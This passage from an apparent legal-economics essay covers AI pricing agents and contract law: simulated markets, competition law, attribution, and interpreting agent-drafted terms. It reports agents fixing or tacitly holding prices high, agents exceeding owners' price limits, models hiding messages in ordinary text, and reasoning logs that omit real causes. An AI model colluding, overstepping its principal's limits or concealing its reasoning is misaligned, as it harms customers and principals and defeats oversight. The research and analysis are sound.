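In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profitability prompt. The average price was $1.79, again well above $1.47. The firms earned about 43% of the extra profit a monopolist could have made, a smaller share than GPT-4 had earned with the same prompt.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested markets with four sellers and models from four companies. The models were the cheapest each company offered, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 rounds. The competitive price in these markets was $1.33 and the monopoly price was $2.05.

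| Sellers | Average price | Share of the extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | $1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | $2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | $1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | $2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | $1.41 | 2% |

The GPT figure is negative because the agents' prices usually drifted so high that customers stopped buying. A regulator who looked only at profits might think this market was competitive, even though its customers paid more than a monopolist would have charged.

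Lee treats the high profits in the Claude and Gemini markets as collusion, but the agents' behaviour looks more like a shared bias. Every Gemini agent opened at exactly $3.00 and every Claude agent at exactly $2.50. Prices fell for about 30 rounds, then mostly stopped moving. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini agents lowered their prices in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%. A seller that cut its price from $2.05 to $1.50 while the others kept theirs unchanged would have raised its profit by about 70%. So prices stayed high mainly because few sellers tried such a cut, not because the others would have punished them.

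Four of the all-Gemini markets got stuck at $3.00, where each seller earned less than half of what it would have made under competition. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but they would have earned more by jointly lowering the price.

Using models from different vendors doesn't reliably reduce collusion. Mixed markets captured 31% of the extra profit on average and single-model markets 40%, a difference that could be due to chance. After correction for the number of comparisons, no mixture differed significantly from the average of its component models, not even the market with one model of each kind, which looks much better in the table. Lee also summarises a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of the same model colluded no more than pairs from different companies.

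Anthropic ran a similar game with three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion, but identical sellers would also match prices if they were competing hard, and the company doesn't say how far above cost the matched prices were.

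Messages between agents are easier to interpret but can also mislead. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, sellers' agents that could chat agreed on price floors and took turns at the profitable trades. Their conduct received a high illegality score in 75% of games with Grok 4 and 32% with Claude Sonnet 4. But *Colosseum* (2026) found what it calls "collusion on paper", in which agents plan to collude but often don't follow through. Models can also hide messages in ordinary-looking text, so an innocent transcript doesn't prove that agents acted independently. A good test for collusion therefore examines prices as well as messages.

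These are all simulations, and real sellers face new competitors, changing costs and customers who complain. Lee cites some evidence from a real market, though not from language models. Research on German petrol stations found that profit margins in local markets with two stations rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

### What competition law looks for

Under competition law, collusion is generally illegal only if there is an agreement. Two roasters who meet and fix the price at $17.50 have made an agreement, but they haven't if each sees the other charging $17.50 and decides not to start a price war, even though cafés pay the same. The distinction makes sense for people, because a business can hardly ignore its rivals' prices. It also gives courts specific evidence to look for, such as a meeting or an email.

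Pricing agents may leave no such evidence. Fish and colleagues quote the economist Timo Klein, who warned in 2020 that collusion by self-learning algorithms could be very difficult to prosecute because the businesses using them may not know what strategy the algorithms have learned. A merchant who asks the model beforehand may be wrongly reassured. GPT-4 answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers.

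Those who think existing law is enough can point out that it already covers the most obvious cases. If agents for rival roasters write to each other and agree on a minimum price, as Anthropic's agents did, the messages are evidence of an agreement, provided the law treats the agents' acts as the roasters' own. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department also warned companies against blaming their software, saying in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He added that a company can't claim to have a serious compliance programme if nobody understands how its pricing technology works. These warnings give companies a reason to monitor their agents, but they don't make parallel pricing illegal where there was no agreement.

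Existing law may also apply to rivals that use the same vendor, depending on what they knew and why they chose it. The law firm Winston & Strawn warns companies against adopting pricing software on the understanding that competitors use it too and that it will help stabilise prices. Two roasters that independently pick the most popular model have no such understanding. The case against them would be stronger if the vendor used one roaster's confidential sales figures to advise the other, because the vendor would be passing information between competitors.

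The opposing view is that the law misses the most important cases. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, customers paid more even though nobody asked for high prices and no agent sent a message. *Institutional AI* (2026) also describes what it calls "vertical tacit collusion", in which platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents, and their strategies reinforce each other without any agreement. A group of US senators introduced a bill against algorithmic price fixing in 2024, which suggests that they saw a gap in the law.

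On the evidence so far, existing law seems adequate when agents negotiate a cartel in writing but not when they keep prices high without communicating. Filling the gap would be difficult. A rule based on conduct might punish the wrong company, since Lee found that the models most inclined to raise prices earned less than the rivals that priced slightly below them. A rule about prompts would have to account for harmless-looking wording that can change prices considerably. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, telling the agents not to collude didn't work, but enforcement from outside the models reduced collusion.

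A ban on prices above the competitive level would be harder still to apply, because nobody knows what that level is outside an experiment. Regulators could instead require vendors to test their pricing agents before selling them, using simulated markets where the competitive price is known. The roasters' agents might behave differently in the real coffee market, but if a model held prices near the monopoly level in every simulation, a regulator would at least have a reason to look more closely.

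## When is a person bound by what an agent agreed?

Suppose the café's agent accepts $19 per kg although the owner set a limit of $18. If there is a contract, the café owes $11,400 for the year's coffee. That leaves it $600 worse off than with no deal, while the roaster gains $3,000.

A court would first have to decide whose act the acceptance was under the legal rule of *attribution*, which treats a system's output as the act of a particular person. Even if the acceptance counts as the café's act, the café may still escape the contract, most likely by showing that there was a mistake the roaster knew about or should have noticed.

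### Contracts that no person has read

The main American law is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that each state enacts separately. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did (Massachusetts Legislature, *Section 14*). So the café can be bound even if nobody read the deal.

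Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters' official comments extend this to the acts of software the person uses, such as automatic orders for supplies when stock runs low. Nobody has to intend each order, because the intention to contract comes from programming and using the machine.

The Act's drafters had in mind software that stays within its preset programming. They foresaw that programs might learn and act more independently, and expected courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if that happened. The Act therefore probably covers language models, although the drafters were thinking about routine orders, not negotiation.

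Section 10 lets an individual cancel after making an error while dealing with the other side's machine, but only if the machine provided no way to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also report the error promptly, return or destroy anything received, and not have benefited from it. A café owner who typed 500 kg instead of 50 into the roaster's ordering system might qualify, but an owner whose agent accepts $19 wouldn't, because the agent made the error.

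Another part of section 10 can apply between two machines. If both sides have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one side uses it, that side can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by using it too. For example, the café and the roaster could agree that each agent will repeat the price and quantity before a deal closes. But section 10 concerns changes and errors in transmission, so it may not cover an acceptance of $19 that arrives exactly as the agent sent it. The ordinary law of mistake applies to errors that section 10 doesn't cover.

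### Why software is not an agent in the legal sense

The café's human buyer is a legal agent. The buyer agrees to act for the café, owes it duties, and may have to compensate the roaster if the buyer claims authority the café never gave. A language model can't agree to such duties or pay compensation, and the roaster can't sue it because it isn't a legal person. The law therefore treats it as a tool for which some person is responsible.

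In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the airline's website ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's statements. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, rejected the argument and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

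The decision is good evidence that a company is responsible for what its chatbot says, but it doesn't settle the café's case. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether the chatbot had made a contract. Moffatt also personally read and believed the chatbot's answer before buying a ticket. If the roaster's agent invents a rival offer and the café's agent raises its bid in response, no person has believed the false claim. A court would have to decide whether an agent's reliance on a false statement counts as reliance by its principal.

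### The United Nations model law

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 for countries to use in their legislation. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality.

Article 7 lets the parties agree on their own procedure for attribution. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide's criteria for identifying that person include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. By these criteria, the user of the café's agent is the café, even if another company built the model and runs it. The café doesn't need to know what its agent is doing, and it can't avoid attribution merely because the result was unexpected.

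Ordinary agency law still applies to the people involved. If a purchasing firm runs the software on the café's behalf, for example, agency law determines whether that firm had the power to bind the café.

Article 8 is an optional exception for unexpected actions. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the roaster can't rely on the acceptance of $19 if two conditions are both met:

- The café could not reasonably have expected its agent to accept that price.
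- The roaster knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the café did not expect it.

The exception covers errors in programming and interference by outsiders, as well as a system that works as designed but produces a surprising result.

The first condition could weaken the café's defence as it becomes better known that agents sometimes exceed price limits. UNCITRAL treats information about how a system works as relevant to what its user could have expected. If a vendor warns that its agents sometimes exceed these limits, as several models did in the tests described earlier, the roaster could argue that the café should have expected it.

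A model law has no force until a country enacts it. More than 90 states have enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, but the new one is at a much earlier stage. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (May 2026), Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner still expected legislation of this kind to take time, which suggests that few states, if any, had enacted the new law by then.

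### European proposals

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner therefore propose contract terms that two companies could include in an agreement covering all their future deals, or that a platform could require its users to accept. The proposal is a working draft from a joint project of UNCITRAL and the European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms. The Institute has not adopted it.

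Under the draft, each party normally bears the legal effects of its own system's actions. The parties can add an exception for an "unexpected outcome" and define that term themselves. One definition covers any action that departs from the parameters the user set in accordance with the contract. If the contract lets the café set its own price limit, an acceptance at $19 would qualify, even if the roaster had no way to know the café's limit was $18.

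This exception would protect the café but could be unfair to the roaster. In one version, the user can reject the unexpected deal or keep it, as long as it gives prompt notice. Suppose the agents settle on $19 and the market price of the same coffee changes the next day. If the price rises to $21, the café keeps the deal and the roaster has to honour it. If the price falls to $17, the café rejects the deal and buys elsewhere, so it benefits from its own agent's error either way. A very short deadline for notice would reduce this advantage. The roaster would also need proof that the café set its $18 limit before the negotiation.

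Under another version, the café can only ask for a review. The deal stands unless the roaster agrees to release the café, and the roaster may not want to give up the extra $3,000.

The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* would give consumers stronger protection. These rules could cover someone whose assistant buys coffee for use at home, but not a café buying from a roaster. Article 6 requires the assistant's supplier to give consumers a way to confirm or object to contracts, or to let them opt out entirely, according to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025). Article 22 limits attribution of the assistant's actions to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations.

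At the webinar, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University questioned whether this was fair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. A shop that has done nothing wrong could lose a sale because of a fault in its customer's software. The consumer rules are a proposal, so no court has to apply them.

### Who should bear the loss?

If an agent is just a tool, its user should bear whatever results from using it. The roaster can then rely on an acceptance without investigating the café's private instructions, and the café has good reason to test its agent. But a rule with no exceptions would hold the café to a price of $1,900 per kg after an obvious malfunction. The laws described above allow exceptions, because they attribute the agent's acts to its user but leave the law of mistake in place.

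Another approach would treat the agent like a human employee with limited authority. When a human buyer breaks a secret instruction, the café is usually still bound if it gave the roaster reason to believe the buyer could agree to the price. Lawyers call this *apparent authority*. The café isn't bound if the roaster knew the buyer had no power to go above $18. These rules suit an agent with a mandate, and Tang noted that even the European rules, which call digital assistants tools, give them some agent-like features. But if the café isn't bound by a human buyer's promise, the roaster may be able to claim against the buyer, whereas with a language model there is no person to claim against.

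The law could also place the loss on whoever could most easily have prevented the error. Section 10 of the American Act already does something similar by favouring the side that used an agreed checking procedure. In the café's case, ordinary software could have blocked any acceptance above $18, so the café should usually bear the loss. If the café's vendor had promised such a block and the block failed, the vendor was better placed to prevent the error.

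Participants in the European Law Institute's webinar discussed whether suppliers are generally best placed to avoid these risks. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that overly rigid obligations could discourage innovation. For a small business, a bigger problem may be that finding out who could have prevented a $600 loss could easily cost more than $600.

These positions are partly compatible, because the vendor's responsibility to the café is separate from the café's responsibility to the roaster. The café could be bound unless the roaster knew or should have known about the error. If bound, the café could then claim its loss from the vendor if the vendor's safeguard had failed. This combination seems best because the roaster can rely on deals that look normal and the vendor still has to keep its promises. The UN Model Law permits this, because it does not affect users'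 claims against their service providers.

### Ether at 250 times the market price

The law of mistake has already had to deal with two programs that made a disastrous contract. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned 13 cryptocurrency trades in April 2017. B2C2, a trading firm, sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin on an exchange run by a company called Quoine. At the market rate, the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin. It happened in three steps:

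1. Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which made most of the offers on the exchange. The program could no longer get prices from other exchanges, and the supply of offers dried up.
2. With so few offers left, the exchange's software calculated that two customers might not be able to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
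3. B2C2's program had too little market data to calculate a price, so it used a fallback that its programmer had built in. This was 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because its customers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew or should have known about.

In Singapore, one side's mistake about a fundamental term can make a contract void if the other side actually knew of the mistake. Under a more flexible rule, it is enough that the other side should have known of the mistake, if it also acted unconscionably. Neither rule is easy to apply when no person on either side knows that a trade is taking place.

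The court's majority decided that the programmer's knowledge was what mattered. Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors, wrote almost all of its software. The judges asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit that. They considered what he knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place.

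The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen had not foreseen the sequence of failures at Quoine. The morning after the trades, he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", but the contracts had already been made, so what he had worked out by then didn't count. The majority also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contracts. Quoine lost on breach of contract by four judges to one.

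Jonathan Mance, who dissented, wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Any such trader would have recognised a serious error, as Boonen did, so Mance would have allowed the trades to be reversed. The majority considered this test artificial. The parties had chosen to trade without a chance to review each deal, and they saw no reason to give the parties that chance afterwards.

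### Nobody programmed the $19

The majority's approach depended on B2C2's program being *deterministic*, meaning the same input always produces the same output. The program offered ether at 10 bitcoin because Boonen had put that number there, and a court could ask him why. The trial judge had left open how the law should treat artificial intelligence that might be said to have "a mind of its own".

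A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the café's agent might accept $19 in one negotiation and refuse it in an identical one. Switching off the randomness would make the agent deterministic in the court's sense, but its acceptance would still result from the model's training, the vendor's standard prompt, the owner's instructions and the roaster's messages. Many people contributed to these, but none decided that the agent should accept $19, so none could explain why it did.

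It is also unclear who the programmer would be. The developer that trained the model knows nothing about local coffee contracts, and the vendor that wrote the standard prompt has never heard of the roaster. The owner knows the business but may have written only a few sentences of instructions.

The test could also protect people who benefit from an obvious error. Suppose the roaster's agent mistakenly offers all 600 kg of coffee for $16, instead of $16 per kg. The café's agent writes in its private reasoning that this must be a mistake, and accepts at once. The owner is asleep, and nobody at the developer or the vendor anticipated anything like this. If only human knowledge counts, nobody knew of the mistake, even though the café has a record of its agent identifying it.

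The Singapore Court of Appeal wanted to avoid this kind of result, and quoted a warning from two legal scholars, Low and Mik, that a party could become immune to claims of mistake simply by using an algorithm. Looking to the programmer was meant to prevent that. This approach works when a programmer has chosen a price or a rule for exploiting errors, but with a language model it could bring the immunity back.

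Mance's test is easier to apply to language models because a court can judge the circumstances without showing that anyone was aware of them at the time. Under this test, a court would probably undo the sale of 600 kg for $16. But the test helps only if the error would be obvious to someone who knew the circumstances, and going a dollar above a secret limit looks like ordinary haggling.

### When the roaster knows about the $18

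Whether the café is bound therefore depends mainly on what the roaster's side knew. The table compares a negotiation in which the limit stayed secret with one in which the café's agent had written, "The owner has to approve any price above $18." In both, the café's agent then accepts $19 without asking the owner.

| Rule | Limit secret | Limit disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer's knowledge | Café bound | Café probably bound, unless a person on the roaster's side knew or had planned to exploit such errors |
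| Reasonable trader's view | Café bound | Café probably not bound |
| Article 8 of the UN Model Law | Café bound | Café probably not bound, if the roaster is treated as knowing what its agent read |
| Apparent authority | Café bound | Café not bound |
| Draft European terms, if they cover the café's own settings | Café can escape | Café can escape |

When the limit is secret, holding the café to the deal seems right. A price of $19 is plausible, the roaster may already have turned down other customers, and the café could have installed a simple check. The owner's best hope is a claim against the vendor, which will depend on what the vendor promised.

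The disclosed limit is harder because the roaster's agent read the message, but the roaster may never have. While drafting the Model Law, UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to determine a party's state of mind when a system acts for it, but left the matter to judges. The sensible answer is to treat the roaster as knowing what its agent received. Otherwise, a business could avoid inconvenient knowledge by letting a model read all its messages. Courts generally treat an employer as knowing what a human employee learns while negotiating for it.

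The wording of the disclosure also matters. If the café's agent had written only "I can't go above $18", the roaster could reasonably have taken it for a bluff, and the later acceptance of $19 would have seemed to confirm this. But a statement that the owner must approve higher prices concerns the agent's authority, not just its bargaining position. The roaster's agent could easily have asked, "Has the owner approved $19?"

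But a café that announces its limit to protect itself from a bad contract reveals its bargaining position. It could instead tell every counterpart at the start that no deal is final until the owner confirms it. The roaster would then know that the agent's acceptance isn't binding, without learning about the $18 limit. The owner would have to check every deal, though, and the roaster could change its mind before the owner replied.

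## How should a court read terms that no person wrote?

Suppose the café orders coffee on a Monday, runs out on Thursday and receives the delivery on Friday. It has lost $800 in sales and wants the roaster to pay. Neither side denies that its agent made a binding contract. But the contract reads only "The supplier will deliver promptly", so a court has to decide whether Friday was late.

### From the words to the context

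Courts generally start with the words, read as part of the whole contract. They then look at the context, such as trade customs, the parties' earlier dealings and how they have carried out the contract so far. If a term could still mean more than one thing, courts ask what each party meant by it and what each knew about the other's meaning. They turn to tie-breaking rules last. Judges disagree about how soon to look beyond the words, and some won't consider evidence of the negotiations unless the text is ambiguous.

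The American case *Frigaliment v B.N.S.* (1960) shows how a court can interpret an ambiguous term. A Swiss company bought "chicken" from a New York seller, expecting young birds, and received older ones fit for stewing. Judge Henry Friendly considered the wording, the parties' messages, the usage of the poultry trade, government regulations and the price, which was below the market price for young birds. The evidence supported both meanings, and the buyer lost because it had to prove that "chicken" had the narrower one.

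Similar evidence might settle the café's dispute. If every roaster in town delivers within two days, a court could read "promptly" to mean within two days. If next-day delivery normally adds a dollar per kg and $16.50 is the ordinary price without it, the café probably wasn't paying for next-day delivery. Conduct counts too, so an owner who accepts four-day deliveries for half a year without complaint will struggle to call the next one late. But conduct usually counts only if the party knew what was happening and could have objected. If the café's agent logged the four-day deliveries as on time and the owner never saw the entries, the owner can argue that nobody at the café accepted that schedule.

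When two agents make a single deal, a court may have little context for interpreting its terms. Hoffman points out in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents* (June 2026) that a judge needs such context to choose the reading that fits it best. The agents have no past dealings with each other and perhaps no shared customs.

### Three meanings of "promptly"

The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, covers differing meanings in sections 20 and 201:

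- If both parties meant the same thing, their meaning governs, even if an outsider would read the words differently.
- If one party knew or should have known what the other meant, and the other had no such warning, the meaning of the party without warning governs.
- Otherwise, neither party has to accept the other's meaning. If the difference is important enough, there is no contract.

*Raffles v Wichelhaus*, an English case from 1864, is the standard example of a contract that fails in this way. A buyer agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called *Peerless*. Two ships of that name sailed from there, one in October and the other in December. The buyer meant the October ship and the seller meant the December one, and the court decided that the buyer didn't have to take the cotton.

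Duhl's *Conscious Ambiguity* discusses a Delaware case in which one side did have warning. United Rentals, an equipment company, wanted a judge to order the investment firm Cerberus to complete a merger. Provisions in their agreement seemed to conflict on whether a court could make such an order. United Rentals lost because it had known that Cerberus thought the agreement ruled this out, and had said nothing.

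These rules work best when a party and its negotiator understand a term the same way. But both agents could take "promptly" to mean within three days while their principals meant two other things.

| Who | Latest on-time delivery for a Monday order | Is Friday late? |
|---|---|---|
| Café owner | Tuesday | Yes |
| Both agents | Thursday | Yes |
| Roaster | The next Monday | No |

If the agents' meaning counts as their principals' meaning, section 201 makes Thursday the deadline. A court might well reach that result if the café's buyer and the roaster's sales manager had negotiated the deal themselves and both meant three days, and it would want to hear from them. But most laws on automated contracts treat a language model as only a tool, and it is hard to see how a tool could supply a meaning that neither principal had.

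If only the principals' meanings count, the court has to ask which side had warning of the other's meaning. In the exchange traced earlier, the café's owner asked for "the next morning", but those words never reached the roaster's side. The roaster's agent wrote that delivery "on our usual run" was no problem. A court could decide that this should have led the café to ask when the van goes out, and apply the roaster's meaning. Or it could find the remark too vague to warn anyone, in which case there may be no contract, as in *Raffles*. Without a contract, the café would still owe a fair price for the coffee it had used, but it couldn't claim for the lost sales. Hoffman, who teaches *Raffles* as a grotesque accident, worries that such cases could become ordinary when agents make the contracts.

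As with the disclosed price limit, a court should probably treat each principal as knowing the messages its agent sent and received, but not as sharing the agent's private interpretation of them. Both sides have access to the messages, and either could have used software to flag an undefined delivery time. The court can then ask how a reasonable café and a reasonable roaster would have read the messages.

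Dan Gervais and John Nay, whose work Hoffman discusses, argue that contract law has always been about outward behaviour. Courts have held a seller to his word even though he swore he was joking. Hoffman thinks this view is better at settling whether someone is bound than what they are bound to do. A reasonable reader may find that the messages support two meanings equally well.

### The rule against the drafter

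If two readings of a term remain equally plausible, a court may apply *contra proferentem* and read the term against the party that supplied it. The rule began in Roman law, and Kryla-Cudna (2025) notes that most modern legal systems recognise it in some form.

Under section 206 of the Restatement, a court choosing among reasonable meanings should generally prefer the one that works against the party "who supplies the words or from whom a writing otherwise proceeds". Article 4.6 of the UNIDROIT Principles, a set of rules that companies can adopt for international contracts, applies the same preference to unclear terms that one party supplied. According to its official comment, the rule is more justified the less the parties negotiated the term. Trans-Lex's *Interpretation against the party that supplied the term* (2016) states a similar principle, with an exception if the parties discussed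 the ambiguity when they made the contract.

If the roaster is the drafter, the court adopts the café's reading and Friday is late. If the café is the drafter, the roaster has until the next Monday. The court doesn't use the agents' three-day meaning in either case, because the rule is to favour one side's interests, not to find a compromise.

The rule is best known from insurance, but Leib and Thel, in *Contra Proferentem and the Role of the Jury in Contract Interpretation* (2015), found that American courts have also applied it to leases, employment contracts, a marriage settlement and a letter from one lawyer to another. Courts don't agree on when to use it. Under California's jury instructions, jurors may use it only if they can't otherwise settle the meaning, while judges in insurance cases often apply it early.

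In commercial cases, judges can end up using the contra proferentem rule to exercise discretion without explaining it. Courts are supposed to use the rule to protect consumers from forms they couldn't negotiate, and between businesses only as a last resort to break a tie, but they often blur the two uses. The English Court of Appeal has been more reluctant to apply it. Allen & Overy's *Contra proferentem rule when interpreting commercial contracts* reports that in *Persimmon Homes v Ove Arup*, the court declined to apply the rule to an exemption clause in a major construction contract.

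Given this unpredictability, surprisingly few businesses exclude the rule. Palia and Scott (2019), in *Construction Clauses in Merger Agreements*, found clauses excluding it in 196 of 831 public-company merger agreements (23.6%). The clauses state that both sides had lawyers and took part in the drafting. A model that has learned from such contracts could easily copy that statement into a coffee deal that no lawyer has seen. A court might then have to decide whether the false statement still shows that the parties wanted to exclude the rule. Laster and Adams (2017), in *Nice Try*, treat these clauses as attempts to pre-empt judges' discretion, so a café shouldn't assume that one will always work.

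### What the rule is for

The usual argument for contra proferentem is that the drafter could have been clearer. Drafters tend to look after their own interests, and some leave a term vague so they can choose its meaning later. If ambiguity counts against them, they have a reason to write more carefully. In the coffee negotiation, though, either agent could have replaced "promptly" with a number of days in a single message, so the argument gives no reason to blame one more than the other. The rule also deters only those who can respond to it. An agent won't learn from losing the case, but the vendor that writes its standard instructions could add a check for undefined times.

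The rule also protects people who must accept the other side's form or go without. That fits an insurance buyer better than a café whose agent could propose changes to every line. Between agents, bargaining power may depend on which side has the stronger model, and the side with the weaker model may write the draft.

Some legal scholars value contra proferentem because it makes the better-informed party disclose what it knows. An insurer knows which losses its policy excludes, and will spell them out if it would otherwise have to cover them. But in the coffee deal both sides had useful information, since the roaster knew the van's schedule and the café knew how soon it needed the beans. Contra proferentem would push whichever side happened to write the sentence to disclose. The rules on differing meanings encourage disclosure better because they depend on what each side knew or should have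 known.

Critics object that contra proferentem doesn't show what anyone agreed to. In *Lamps Plus v Varela* (2019), an employee wanted to bring a class claim under an ambiguous arbitration agreement that his employer had written. A lower court read the ambiguity against the employer, and the US Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the rule applies only after a court has failed to find the parties' intent, so it couldn't show that the employer had consented to class arbitration.

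The decision rests on federal arbitration law, so it doesn't abolish the rule for coffee contracts. Its criticism of the rule is right, but has less force when two agents wrote the term and the principals never shared an intention that the rule could override.

In *Flipping the Script* (2009), Horton defends a strict version of the rule for standard forms, in which courts apply it first rather than only as a tiebreaker. He argues that a mass-produced term should mean the same thing for every customer. For example, Ford promised buyers of its F-150 trucks an "upgraded radiator". When buyers complained that they had received the standard one, Ford argued that its own phrase was ambiguous. This helped Ford because an ambiguous promise can require separate evidence from each buyer, which makes a class action difficult. Reading the phrase against Ford from the start would remove that advantage.

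Horton's argument suits a platform that puts the same delivery clause into thousands of coffee contracts, but not a sentence that two agents composed for one deal. Even with standard forms, the rule may not produce clearer writing. Boardman's *Contra Proferentem* (2006) suggests that companies keep an ambiguous clause once courts have ruled on it because the companies then know what it means in practice and can plan around it, even if it still confuses customers.

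### Who is the drafter?

To apply the rule to the coffee contract, a court also has to identify a drafter. University of Waterloo's *Contra proferentem* quotes an English judgment, *Oxonica v Neuftec*, in which the judge complains that the maxim is itself ambiguous because it doesn't settle who "puts forward" the wording.

Suppose the café's agent first asked for "prompt delivery" and the roaster's agent agreed. The roaster's ordering platform then produced the contract from a template, which turned the phrase into "The supplier will deliver promptly".

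| Who counts as the drafter | Result for the café | Conduct the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The side whose agent proposed the words (the café) | Friday is on time | Getting the other agent to propose the wording |
| The side that supplied the template (the roaster) | Friday is late | Writing clear templates, or using the other side's |
| The model's developer | No answer | None, because the developer isn't a party |
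| Nobody | Depends on the other evidence and who must prove the case | Keeping a record of what one asked for |

A court could easily tell from the transcript who proposed the words, but reading them against that party would penalise the café for raising the subject of delivery. The roaster's agent could also exploit the rule by writing, "Please put your delivery needs in your own words," and accepting whatever vague phrase came back, leaving the café with the blame. Developers who trained agents to do well in later disputes might teach them this trick without intending to. If both agents used it, each would wait for the other to write the clause. Blaming the last editor wouldn't help, because an agent could leave the final edit to its counterpart.

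Existing law gives more support to counting the template's supplier as the drafter. In Missouri, a party that adopts and submits someone else's wording can count as its drafter, according to *Section 2.20 Ambiguities Should Be Construed Against the Drafter* (2016). Law Journal Newsletters' *Returning Contra Proferentem to Its Roots* (2012) similarly treats an insurance customer's side as the drafter when the customer's broker writes the policy and refuses the insurers' changes.

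By analogy, a template from the café's vendor would count against the café, even if the owner had never seen it. This seems harsh, but the vendor can correct a template once for all its customers, and customers can choose a vendor with clear templates. The argument is weaker here because the roaster's platform only rephrased what the café's agent had asked for.

*Artificial Incompetence?* (2026) includes the model's designer among those who might be accountable for harm from an AI-drafted contract. That could be a good reason to let the café claim compensation from the developer, but it doesn't help a court choose between Tuesday and the next Monday. The developer isn't a party to the contract, and if both agents ran on its model, reading the term against its customer would mean reading it against both parties.

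If nobody counts as the drafter, the court looks for the reasonable reading and, if that doesn't settle the meaning, applies the burden of proof. The café would have to show that Friday was late, just as the buyer in *Frigaliment* had to show that "chicken" meant young birds. This tends to favour the party being sued. If the café had refused to pay and the roaster had sued for the money, the roaster might have had to prove that it delivered on time.

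It seems most sensible to count unchanged template wording against the side that supplied it, and wording the agents worked out together against neither side. Software can record every edit, so the two are usually easy to tell apart. An agent could try to keep its principal's template from counting against the principal by getting the other side to make a trivial change, such as replacing "will deliver promptly" with "shall promptly deliver". Courts should therefore ask whether an edit affected the disputed meaning.

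### Messages, instructions and reasoning logs

A negotiation between agents can leave a much fuller record than one between people, but not all of it is good evidence of what the terms mean. The messages the agents exchanged are the most useful part, because both sides had them before the dispute began.

A contract may restrict the use of the messages as evidence. In *The Interpretation of Commercial Contracts*, Benoliel found that 75.28% of 1,521 commercial contracts contained a *merger clause*, which typically declares the written document to be the complete agreement. Such a clause would stop the café from adding a promise that appears only in the messages. Many American courts would still let the café use the messages to explain an ambiguous word, while English courts generally would not. Losing this evidence matters more if drafting software tends to drop details. If the roaster's agent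 wrote "within a week" and the software shortened it to "promptly", the messages may be the only reliable record of what the two sides discussed.

Each principal's private instructions can show what that principal meant, but not what the other side should have understood, since the other side couldn't see them. The principals also wrote them before they had a dispute to win. The café would want the court to see its owner's original request for coffee "the next morning, like now". But the same file contains the $18 limit, which the roaster could use when the contract comes up for renewal. A court could let the café disclose only the passages about delivery, after a neutral person checked that it hadn't left out anything relevant.

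Reasoning logs are harder to interpret. Hoffman separates records of what an agent did from records of why it did it. Companies are already good at recording an agent's instructions, its authority and the commitments it made, with the time of each, but a record of why it acted may not exist. He cites Anthropic research in which planted hints changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers, but the model's written reasoning acknowledged them only about a quarter of the time. So if the café's agent wrote that "promptly" meant three days, this doesn't prove it accepted the term for that reason.

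Such an entry can still be evidence of what a party had reason to know. Suppose the roaster's agent had written, "They probably expect next-day delivery, so I won't mention the weekly van." Even if this isn't why the agent kept quiet, it shows that someone with the same messages could have worked out what the café wanted. That would support a finding that the roaster, like United Rentals, had reason to know.

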